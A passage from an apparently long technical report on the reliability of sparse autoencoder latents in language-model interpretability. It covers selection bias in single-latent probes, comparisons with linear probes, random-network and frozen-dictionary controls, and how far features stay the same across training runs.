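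A probe on a single latent has very few weights to fit, but it can still overfit through the choice of latent. When a researcher searches a dictionary of 65,536 latents, any one of them could separate the training examples by luck.

If a latent's values have nothing to do with the concept, its AUC is 0.5 on average. With $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative examples, it varies around that average with a standard deviation of

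$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1n_0}}.$$

With 50 examples of each class, $\sigma$ is √(101/30,000), or 0.058. The highest of $m$ independent values from a bell curve is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations above the average. For 65,536 values this formula gives 4.7, but a more exact calculation gives 4.3. The best latent's expected AUC is therefore 0.5 + 4.3 × 0.058, or about 0.75.

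| Examples per class | Standard deviation | Best of 65,536 uninformative latents | The same latent on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

A latent chosen in advance would reach an AUC of 0.75 by chance on 50 examples per class only about once in 120,000 tries, but chance alone would produce the same score for the best of 65,536 latents. The best score expected by chance depends much more on the number of examples than on the size of the dictionary. With a million latents and the same number of examples, it would rise only to about 0.78.

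Testing the chosen latent on new examples removes the inflation, because those examples played no part in choosing it. The latent is uninformative, so its expected AUC on them is 0.5. With only 50 new examples per class, though, the measured AUC would fall between 0.39 and 0.61 about 95% of the time.

Testing on held-out data works only if the researcher makes every choice before looking at the test set. Someone who picks a latent from each of ten dictionaries and reports the best of the ten test scores would get about 0.59 by chance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes a careful procedure. The researchers tuned their probes by repeatedly holding back a fifth of the training data and choosing the latents again from the rest each time. They also removed test texts that appeared in the training set.

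The calculation assumes that the latents are independent, that the examples are independent, and that each latent takes a different value on every example. Real latents overlap, so the effective number of chances is smaller than 65,536. They are also zero on most inputs, and a latent that fires on only ten of the 100 examples can't have an AUC above 0.60, even if all ten are positive. The figure of 0.75 is therefore closer to a worst case. It applies best when researchers average each latent over long texts, which leaves fewer zeros. Using examples from the same document raises the figure, because 50 of them may contain no more information than five independent ones.

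Anyone who wants to detect rare misbehaviour in AI systems may have only a few examples of it. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from as few as one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds of negative examples raised the AUC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average, compared with using equal numbers of positives and negatives. But extra negatives can't make up for a lack of positives when the researcher is choosing a single latent. With five positives and any large number of negatives, the best of 65,536 uninformative latents would have an AUC of about 0.95 by chance. Tyagi and Heimersheim give their sparse probes 1,024 latents instead of one, and they measure every probe on a separate test set.

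Testing on new examples from the same dataset doesn't reveal whether a latent relies on surface differences between the classes. A latent that separates the classes by punctuation will do so again on a test set with the same punctuation differences.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the largest test of whether latents make better probes. They argued that if a dictionary separates a network's concepts, a probe built from the dictionary's latents should need less data and be less affected by irrelevant detail. They used 113 two-class datasets covering topics such as grammar, the emotions in tweets and whether a headline made the front page. They took activations from the last token of each text, mostly in Gemma-2-9B, and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

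The probes on latents used 16 or 128 latents from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million. Five kinds of probe on the raw activations served as baselines, from logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) to small neural networks. Choosing the best of several dictionaries by test score would have given the latents an unfair advantage, so the researchers simulated someone who has to choose a method without seeing the test set:

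1. For each dataset, pick the baseline that does best on validation data and record its AUC on the test set.
2. Add the latent probes to the list of candidates, pick again, and record the new test AUC.
3. Compare the two.

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the latent probes won the validation round on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers had expected little benefit under such easy conditions, and so they tried four harder ones:

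| Condition | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | As few as two training examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | Positives made up 5% to 95% of the examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Wrong labels | Flipped up to half of the training labels | No meaningful improvement |
| Shifted test data | Changed the language, names or style of the test examples in eight datasets | Latent probes often did worse |

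In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared one latent probe directly with logistic regression.

One latent shows why shifted data caused trouble. It was labeled "mentions of living rooms", and it detected the phrase "living room" in new English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. The latent fired more strongly on the English phrase than on any of 15 translations, and it did not fire at all on the French one. The label was too broad, but an ordinary held-out test had supported it.

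The datasets also contained surface differences. One latent separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops. The AI-written texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. The latent's label had the advantage of making this flaw easy to notice, but checking where the logistic regression fired most strongly would also have revealed it.

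Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for latents on one dataset, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to explain the difference. Probes on latents beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets when both used the last token. They won on 19.6% when they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text while the baselines still used only the last token. Their share of wins fell to 8.7% when the researchers gave the baselines a probe that learns how much weight to put on each token.

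These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper mentions a sample of 60 for this test. Either way, the result depends on a handful of datasets. The drop still shows that much of the apparent advantage came from a weak baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against attributing every disagreement between studies to weak baselines. Studies with positive results also chose latents differently, used other classifiers and took activations from different places, so they don't necessarily contradict this one.

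The latents had one partial success. A single latent for ungrammatical text often differed from the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict differed from 25% of the labels. On the sentences in that 25%, the latent was more accurate than logistic regression, probably because a single latent has little capacity to fit errors in the labels. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled ones.

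Kantamneni and colleagues tested latents from eight sparse autoencoder designs and found only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement in the newer designs. They describe their study as one data point and acknowledge that even a perfect dictionary might give probes only a small advantage.

### New combinations of concepts

Linear probes also have difficulty with unfamiliar data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. It points out that even when a network stores every concept as a direction, a linear probe may be unable to recover a concept because superposition makes the directions overlap.

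In the made-up dictionary from the start of this report, French has the direction (1, 0), legal language (0, 1) and computer code (−0.6, −0.8). A researcher wants to detect French, but the training set contains only French legal texts and legal texts that contain code. The probe's direction is the difference between the two classes, (1.6, 0.8), and its threshold is halfway between them.

| Text | Activation | Probe's score (threshold 0.8) | Probe's answer |
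|---|---|---|---|
| French legal text | (1, 1) | 2.4 | French |
| Legal text with code | (−0.6, 0.2) | −0.8 | Not French |
| French comment in code (new) | (0.4, −0.8) | 0 | Not French |

The probe is perfect on the training combinations, including new examples of them, but it fails on the third combination. In training, the absence of code was as good a sign as the presence of French, and the probe used both. A probe that relied only on the first coordinate would get all three combinations right, but the training data gives no reason to prefer it. With many more concepts, there may be no linear probe that works. One can still solve the example by finding the fewest directions that add up to the activation, since only French plus code gives (0.4, −0.8) without negative amounts.

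Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this idea on simulated activations with 50 to 10,000 concepts, where they knew the true directions. A search of this kind, run separately for each input with the true directions, classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly. When the search learned the directions from data, it beat the linear probe with up to 500 concepts (92% against 83% in one comparison) but did worse with more. Sparse autoencoder latents had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

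They then kept the directions a sparse autoencoder had learned but replaced its encoder with the more careful search. This barely helped, so the main problem in these simulations was the dictionary's incorrect directions rather than the weak encoder.

It is still unknown how often this failure affects probes on real language models. On eight text datasets with Gemma-2-2B, the search with learned directions averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for probes on raw activations and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. But these tests contained only familiar combinations, because no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts in ordinary text.

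### Latents that lose to a probe

A latent can score lower than a probe on raw activations and still be perfectly interpretable. The probe is trained on labelled examples and can combine every dimension of the layer to fit the researcher's concept. The latent is learned without labels and may represent something narrower. For example, a latent might fire on every French noun and on nothing else. If a fifth of the words in French text are nouns, its AUC for detecting French words is only 0.60, while a probe on raw activations might reach 0.99. The label "French nouns" would still have perfect specificity and sensitivity. The probe's score might also partly reflect surface differences that the latent correctly does not respond to.

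A probe can show that information is present in a model without dividing it into parts that people can name and test separately. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that, in a model trained on neutrino detector data, a linear probe predicted errors in the reconstructed direction of events with an AUC of 0.925. No single latent met the study's criteria for that task, but the dictionary had separate latents for two kinds of detector activity, "clean" and "auxiliary", which principal component analysis had merged into one direction.

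If a dictionary loses to a probe, it hasn't isolated the researcher's concept in a single latent. If a latent is labelled with that concept, the label is wrong or incomplete. For someone who already has labelled examples and only wants a detector, the simpler probe is then the better choice.

Narrow latents become a less plausible explanation for a probe's poor accuracy as the probe uses more of them. A probe with 128 latents could combine latents for French nouns, French verbs and many other parts of French, so if it still does worse than a probe on raw activations, the dictionary has probably lost some of the information or spread it over too many latents. The researcher's concept might also differ from the network's, but that can't be the whole explanation, because raw-activation probes also do better on synthetic data with known features, where *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports F1 scores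 of 0.97 against 0.88.

Winning the comparison would also prove less than it seems to, because the network might not use the information that the latent carries. Korznikov and colleagues also found that probes with five latents did only 3–8% worse when parts of the dictionary were random.

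## Whether learned features beat random ones

A latent can fire on exactly what its label describes even if the network never learned the feature. The pattern may already be in the text, or a random direction may happen to pick it out. To test for this, researchers replace a learned part of the setup with a random one and repeat the analysis. The meaning of the result depends on which part they replaced.

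### Rotating the neurons

An early version of this control comes from image recognition. A 2013 study by Szegedy and colleagues reported that random mixtures of neurons were as easy to interpret as the neurons themselves. If so, a neuron that seems to detect lamps would not be special, since almost any mixture would seem to detect something.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested this on a layer of 256 neurons in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They collected images labelled with 1,197 concepts, mostly outlined pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they marked the image regions with the top 0.5% of its activations and compared them with the regions showing each concept. They scored each match by dividing the area of overlap by the total area the two sets of regions covered. A neuron counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if that score exceeded 0.04,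 and they rated the layer by how many different concepts its neurons detected.

Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation $Q$ to the layer's activations $f(x)$ and scored the 256 new coordinates of $Qf(x)$ in the same way. The rotated layer detected 80% fewer concepts, though it lost no information, because the next layer can undo the rotation and classify every image exactly as before. Smaller rotations reduced the number of detected concepts by less. They concluded that training had aligned some concepts with individual neurons.

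The threshold of 0.04 is low. If a neuron's regions and a concept's regions have the same area, only about 8% of each needs to overlap. But the same threshold applied before and after the rotation, so it can't easily explain such a large drop.

Other results in the study also suggest that the detectors come from training. Detectors for objects and their parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect if detectors reflect what a network has to learn.

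Rotating the activations isn't a useful control for sparse autoencoders. A dictionary trained on rotated activations can rotate its own directions and encoder weights to match, which gives the same latents and the same loss. Researchers therefore have to randomize something else.

### What each control removes

| Control | What becomes random | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Everything the network learned | The text, the architecture and the dictionary's training |
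| Noise as input | The vector a token receives, which changes at every occurrence | The network's trained weights and the dictionary's training |
| Frozen decoder | The dictionary's directions | The trained network and an encoder that learns when each latent fires |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The starting directions, which can then move only a limited distance | The trained network and an encoder that learns when each latent fires |
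| Frozen encoder | The weights that determine what each latent responds to | The trained network, with learned directions and firing thresholds |

The first control tests whether the network learned a feature. The frozen dictionaries don't test this, because they all use activations from a trained network. If one scores well, the dictionary may not have needed much training, but the network may still have learned the features.

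### Dictionaries for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained dictionaries on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, drawn with the same mean and variance as each trained set of weights
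- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with noise as input, so that a word receives a different random vector each time it appears

The researchers scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each dictionary with fuzzing, the autointerp test that uses marked tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The trained network had a clearer advantage in the smallest models. With noise as input, scores were close to chance.

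For the large models, the score depended more on consistent input than on whether the network was trained. Scores were good when a network with random weights received ordinary text and poor when a trained network received noise. The dictionary's quality also had surprisingly little effect. For a one-billion-parameter model, the researchers trained a deliberately small dictionary that allowed only four active latents at a time. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately, but its autointerp scores were similar.

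The study uses too few random networks for a formal test. With one random network per comparison, the smallest possible p-value from the formula given earlier is (1 + 0)/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Heap and colleagues repeated the measurements with five random seeds, but only for the smallest model. The shortage of random networks matters little for their main point, that high scores don't require a trained network.

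### One token or many

The printed examples show that most of the latents in the random networks fire on a single token, such as "papers", "trainers", "small" or "tasks", which the scores did not capture. The labels can make these latents sound more sophisticated than they are. In its top examples, one latent fires on "Stark" in Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the character Tony Stark, but its label describes nouns for people or entities that have authority over something.

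Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens:

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $v$ in its top-activating examples. A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0. One that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

In the trained networks, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features. In the random networks, it was generally lower and didn't rise this way. But entropy alone doesn't measure abstraction, because it was also consistently high for the noise control, whose latents fired on a wide variety of tokens for no describable reason.

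Entropy and autointerp score are more informative together. In the random networks, latents that fired on more tokens tended to have worse scores. The trained network also had latents that fired on many tokens and still had accurate labels. These are the best candidates for features that come from training, but averaging over all latents hides them.

This matches the 2023 experiment on a one-layer model with shuffled weights, where single-token latents also had high scores. Several researchers made the same point in an online discussion of the result, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*. One was willing to bet that latents from random networks are much worse than those from trained ones, and blamed the evaluation methods for missing the difference. This is a defense of dictionaries, but not of using autointerp scores as evidence of learned features. Heap and colleagues largely agree,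 since they don't claim that dictionaries for trained models find nothing more than those for random models.

### Why random networks have readable latents

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that text is already sparse, because any particular word or subject is absent from most passages, and random networks preserve this structure. The other is that random networks amplify sparse structure or even create it.

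The first is easy to see for a single layer that only multiplies by a table of weights. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists how strongly each feature is present and the columns of $D$ are the features' directions. A layer with random weights $W$ outputs

$$Wx=(WD)z.$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but $z$ is the same, so the output is as sparse a combination of features as the input was. In the earlier made-up dictionary, French has the direction (1, 0) and legal language (0, 1). The random weights

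$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

send these to (2, −1) and (1, 1). A French legal text at (1, 1) moves to (3, 0), which is still the sum of the French and legal directions. A dictionary trained on the output could have a perfectly good "French" latent although the layer had learned nothing about French.

Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues ran simulations. They generated data from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, along with unstructured noise of the same mean and spread, and passed both through a small random network. Before this step, a sparse autoencoder could describe the data much more sparsely than the noise at the same accuracy. Afterwards, both were fairly sparse and the difference was much smaller. Ordinary word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network. This supports the second hypothesis,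 because the network seems to have made even noise look sparse.

Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in language models. The noise control's low scores suggest that sparsity alone isn't enough for good labels. The latents also have to respond to something that recurs, as tokens do in ordinary text.

The argument also predicts that training should make a bigger difference when the useful concepts aren't already sparse in the input. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess-playing models that fits this prediction. Dictionaries recovered meaningful structure much better from trained models than from random ones. A knight fork, for example, depends on the positions of several pieces, so a dictionary can't find it by detecting one recurring token.

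Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They too found that dictionaries for a random network could have high autointerp scores. But they also trained dictionaries repeatedly from different random starts and looked for latents whose directions reappeared in nearly every run. The share of such latents was large for the trained GPT-2 and far smaller for the random one.

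This distinguishes the two networks, which autointerp scores don't, but it doesn't directly test meaning. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and these dictionaries had 16,384 latents. If the latents for a random network mostly detect single tokens, each run may cover a different subset of the vocabulary.

### Frozen dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained network and restricted the dictionary instead. Most of their results are for the middle of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 latents. They compared fully trained dictionaries with all three kinds of frozen dictionary on four measures.

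**Variance explained** is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces. **Autointerp** is the accuracy of the detection test, which uses equal numbers of passages that do and don't activate the latent. **Sparse probing** is the accuracy of a probe on a single latent. Guessing would score 0.5 on both autointerp and sparse probing.

**Causal editing** uses the RAVEL test. The researchers take the activation for "Paris", replace some of its latents' values with those for "Tokyo" and check the model's answers. A good edit might change the answer for the country to Japan but leave the answer for the language as French. The score averages how often the intended answer changes and how often the other answers stay the same.

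These results are for about 160 active latents per token. JumpReLU and BatchTopK are designs that differ in how they determine which latents are active.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, JumpReLU | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Variance explained, BatchTopK | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Autointerp, BatchTopK | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | About 30% of latents above 0.7 |
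| Sparse probing, BatchTopK | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing, BatchTopK | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's summary, the baselines "match" fully trained dictionaries, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for autointerp, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The autointerp and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing score from the frozen decoder. (The main text gives the autointerp score as 0.88.) No single baseline achieves all three scores. The soft-frozen decoder scores only 0.66 on probing, and the frozen decoder only 0.55 on editing.

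The trained dictionaries explain more variance than all the baselines. Completely freezing the decoder or the encoder cuts explained variance by about a third or more. The fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons, across two designs, two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. Training therefore improves reconstruction, but this doesn't show that the latents represent concepts.

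Autointerp scores hardly differ between the fully trained dictionary and the soft-frozen one. Some of the soft-frozen latents had plausible labels for concepts such as future deadlines and kindness. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7, compared with an average of 0.90 for the trained dictionary. So scores do fall when the latents' firing patterns are random. Even so, 30% is a notable share for a random encoder, although the negative passages were random and therefore easy to reject.

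Sparse probing gives the strongest result against the trained dictionary. With completely fixed directions, the best latent scored 0.69, only 0.03 below the trained dictionary. The researchers attribute this partly to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will line up with a concept by chance. However, Chanin found that two single scores on this benchmark must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable, so the test isn't precise enough to confirm a gap this small. The gap was also larger in a later layer of Gemma, where the trained BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.81 and the best baseline 0.76.

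**Causal editing** scores are easy to misread because an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. Such an edit never changes the intended answer but always leaves the others alone. One frozen dictionary for Llama explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5, yet it scored 0.49 on editing. Measured from 0.5, the fully trained BatchTopK dictionary in the table gains 0.22, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder 0.05, so the frozen decoder falls well short of the trained dictionary. In the later Gemma layer and in Llama, even the trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so there was little for the baselines to match.

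The tests of significance also depend on the baseline:

| Baseline | Trained dictionary significantly better at probing | Significantly better at editing |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-frozen decoder | 2 of 6 comparisons | 0 of 6 |
| Frozen decoder or encoder | 19 of 24 | 20 of 24 |

Each comparison used only three training runs per dictionary, which may be too few to detect a difference. The rows still differ clearly, and the evidence that training makes no difference comes mostly from the soft-frozen decoder.

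### How much a soft-frozen dictionary can learn

The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets each one move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. This allows a direction to turn by almost 37 degrees, though Korznikov and colleagues describe the adjustment as very limited.

Let $u$ be a latent's random starting direction and $v$ the direction of a concept, both of length one and perpendicular to each other. At the start, the latent's direction has nothing to do with the concept. Training can move it to

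$$d=0.8\,u+0.6\,v.$$

This vector also has length one, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine with the start is 0.8, which the rule allows, and its cosine with the concept is 0.6. Raising the latent by 10 now moves the activation 6 units towards the concept and 8 units in a direction that may have little effect on the answer being tested.

A cosine of 0.6 is very high for these activations, which have 2,304 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Even the closest of 73,728 random starting directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given concept's direction. Training could then raise that cosine to 0.67.

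Several latents together can align more closely with a concept than one can alone. If ten latents start in perpendicular directions, each moves as far as possible towards the same concept, and all ten fire equally strongly, their sum has a cosine of 0.92 with the concept. This is because their contributions along $v$ add up, while their random parts point in different directions.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a given feature lies within the permitted distance of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This makes it practically impossible for a latent to point exactly at an arbitrary concept, but it can still point largely towards one.

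They also tried tighter limits, and the results show how much the movement matters. The second column below is calculated from the geometry, and the rest are their results for BatchTopK. Every dictionary started from directions drawn uniformly at random.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest cosine with a perpendicular concept | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
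| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (completely frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

(The frozen decoder in the main comparison scored slightly higher on probing, at 0.69. Its random directions followed the spread of real activations, so they weren't entirely uninformed.)

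The researchers point to how little the editing score falls as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95. But in the bottom row, where the directions can't move at all, the score is close to that of an edit that does nothing. Letting each direction turn by 18 degrees, the limit in the row above, restores most of the trained dictionary's advantage. This suggests a different reading, that most of the advantage comes from the small part of each direction that training can change.

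Probing behaves differently because it depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The encoder is free to learn with both the frozen and the soft-frozen decoder. A latent can therefore learn to fire on French text even if its decoder direction is random, though it would then add the wrong vector to the reconstruction. Autointerp has the same limitation because it also uses only the firing pattern. Neither the probing score nor the autointerp score from a frozen decoder shows what a completely random dictionary would achieve.

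The frozen encoder is a stricter test of firing patterns, and its probing score of 0.64 is well above 0.5. The network's training could still contribute to this score, because the encoder's random directions are applied to activations from a trained network, which may group similar texts together. Measuring how much of the 0.64 depends on what the network learned would require running the same frozen encoder on a network with random weights.

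The standard scores still don't show that a dictionary has found the network's features. Even fully trained dictionaries may rely on directions that have moved only a little from their random starts. In one training run, variance explained reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most directions were still close to where they started, and ended at about 0.86. A dictionary whose directions are each mostly random can also match a fully trained one at editing facts, so a good editing score isn't evidence that a latent's direction is accurate. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not of dictionaries themselves.

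### A stricter test of labels

If the standard scores are too lenient, a harder test might separate learned dictionaries from random ones. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) provides some evidence of this from a project on predicting whether clinical trials will be completed. Shen used a dictionary of 65,536 latents for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had a language model name the latents that fired often enough in descriptions of trials. A second language model, given only the name, had to pick out the new passages on which the latent fired. Shen kept a name only if these answers correlated at 0.7 or higher with the latent's actual firing.

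Only 1,772 of the 11,082 named latents (16%) passed. Shen then compared probes built on the trained dictionary, a random dictionary and the model's neurons. The share of a probe's inputs that could be named was roughly half as large for the random dictionary and the neurons as for the trained dictionary.

A twofold difference is much larger than the gap between 0.88 and 0.90, so the trained dictionary did provide something that a random one lacked. But the result comes from one model and one specialised kind of text, and it concerns the inputs that the probes selected, not random samples of latents. A random dictionary also produced a fair number of latents that passed, so a name that passes this test could still belong to an untrained direction.

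### What passing and failing imply

| Control | If the trained system does clearly better | If it does no better |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The network's training contributed to the score | The text and the architecture can produce the score without training |
| Noise as input | The score depends on patterns that recur in the input | The test gives good scores even when there is nothing consistent to describe |
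| Frozen decoder | Learning the directions helped | The score is no evidence that the learned directions are right |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Directions need to move further than the limit allows | A learned encoder and limited movement are enough |
| Frozen encoder | Learning what each latent responds to helped | Random readings of the activations are enough |

If learned features fail to beat random ones on one score, a different measure may still distinguish the two systems, as entropy did for Heap and colleagues. The failure also does not mean that the learned features' labels are wrong.

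If dictionaries for a trained network score higher on average than those for random networks, training made some difference, but any particular latent may be one that a random network would also have produced. A claim about one latent needs a test that the latent would fail if the simplest rival explanation were true. For a latent that seems to detect a word's meaning, that rival explanation is that it detects the token.

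The addition latent in Claude 3 Sonnet has already passed a test of this kind, since it fired on the name "bar" only when the function added its inputs. A random network also mixes in some information from the surrounding text, so it might distinguish a plus sign from a multiplication sign. It is much less likely to produce a latent that still fires correctly when "bar" only calls another function that does the adding. Researchers could test this directly by training a dictionary on a randomised copy of the model and searching it just as thoroughly for a latent that passes the same tests.

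## Whether the features are unique and correct

Sparse autoencoders start training from random weights, so two runs on the same activations may learn different latents. A latent can therefore fit its label and come from a trained network, yet be missing from a second run's dictionary. If the second run has no "dashboard" latent, the first run's latent may still describe the network's activity well, but it is hard to call it the network's own unit.

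### Matching two dictionaries

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 20156 in one run has no special connection with latent 20156 in the next. Researchers compare their directions instead. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. These are the similarities between the earlier made-up dictionary and a second one:

| | Latent 1 (0.96, 0.28) | Latent 2 (−0.8, −0.6) | Latent 3 (0.8, 0.6) |
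|---|---|---|---|
| French (1, 0) | 0.96 | −0.80 | 0.80 |
| Legal language (0, 1) | 0.28 | −0.60 | 0.60 |
| Computer code (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.80 | 0.96 | −0.96 |

Of the six ways to pair the latents one to one, the best one pairs French with latent 1, code with latent 2 and legal language with latent 3, with an average similarity of 0.84. Researchers often count a latent as shared if its match has a similarity of at least 0.7. By that rule, French and code are shared but legal language is not, which makes it an "orphan". For large dictionaries, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every one.

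A looser method matches each latent to its nearest neighbour, even if another latent has the same one. Latents 1 and 3 are both closest to French, so all three latents in the second dictionary would then have a match above 0.7. On real dictionaries, the two methods mostly agree.

A cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of almost 46 degrees between two directions. That is still a strict standard in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where even the closest of thousands of random directions to a given direction would be nearly perpendicular to it.

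### Changing the seed or the amount of data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M. The two runs used the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. A latent counted as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched the same latent in the other dictionary, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For a dictionary of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

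Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The nine dictionaries together would therefore contain about 100,000 latents that appeared only once, three times the number in a single dictionary.

Shared latents were easier to explain on average, but some orphans had very good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on the detection test. Its match in the other dictionary had a similarity of about 0.10. This example shows that a clear gallery entry doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same feature. It doesn't show how common such latents are, because Paulo and Belrose picked it for its high score.

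The amount of training data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. These are their results for the BatchTopK design on Gemma-2-2B:

| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder lead to the same counterpart | Also have similarities above 0.7 |
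|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Most benchmark scores changed little, so they gave little indication that 98% of the latents in the smallest run lacked a close match in the reference. At 50 million tokens, the dictionaries differed significantly from the reference on only one of eight measures, which tests whether removing latents makes a model forget a topic. At five million, they differed significantly on three, by at most 0.032. The tests compared only four configurations, so they could easily have missed moderate differences.

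The middle column probably overstates the agreement. Ghosh and colleagues print three matched pairs from another design, and two of them have the same latent number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights, in which case some latents may match because of that shared start. 100% is also the wrong comparison for the 28.9%, since two full-size runs with different seeds probably wouldn't match completely.

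One reader of Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet informally compared the latents listed for two of its dictionaries. Of 22 safety-related latents listed for the one-million-latent dictionary, the reader found only 7 in some related form in the list for the 34-million-latent dictionary. The lists weren't exhaustive, so the larger dictionary may well contain some of the other 15.

### Can training reach a single answer?

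Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reporting an average matched similarity of about 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on language-model activations. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 30% because the two measure different things. If 60% of latents matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80 even though 40% were orphans.

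They also give conditions under which only one dictionary is possible, apart from the order and scale of its latents. Each activation must be an exact combination of at most *k* directions, and no two such combinations may produce the same activation. The data must also include a sufficiently rich set of examples. The theorem they use guarantees this with a set of

$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

examples, where $m$ is the number of latents. For 16 latents with three active at a time, that is 940,800. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, it is about 10³⁶³, far more than anyone could collect. Fewer may be enough in practice. In a simulation with 16 known features in eight dimensions, 50,000 examples sufficed for a TopK dictionary to reach an average similarity of 0.97 with the true features, compared with 0.63 for a standard sparse autoencoder. But real dictionaries also leave reconstruction errors, so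 the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

In that simulation, the more consistent design was also the more correct one, and Song and colleagues propose using consistency as a proxy for correctness when the true features are unknown. Consistency is harder to interpret in real models, where Paulo and Belrose found standard dictionaries more consistent than TopK ones, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The standard dictionaries could be closer to the truth there, or their runs could all contain the same errors. Feature absorption is one such error, because the sparsity penalty favours it in every run.

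### Unstable latents in stable regions

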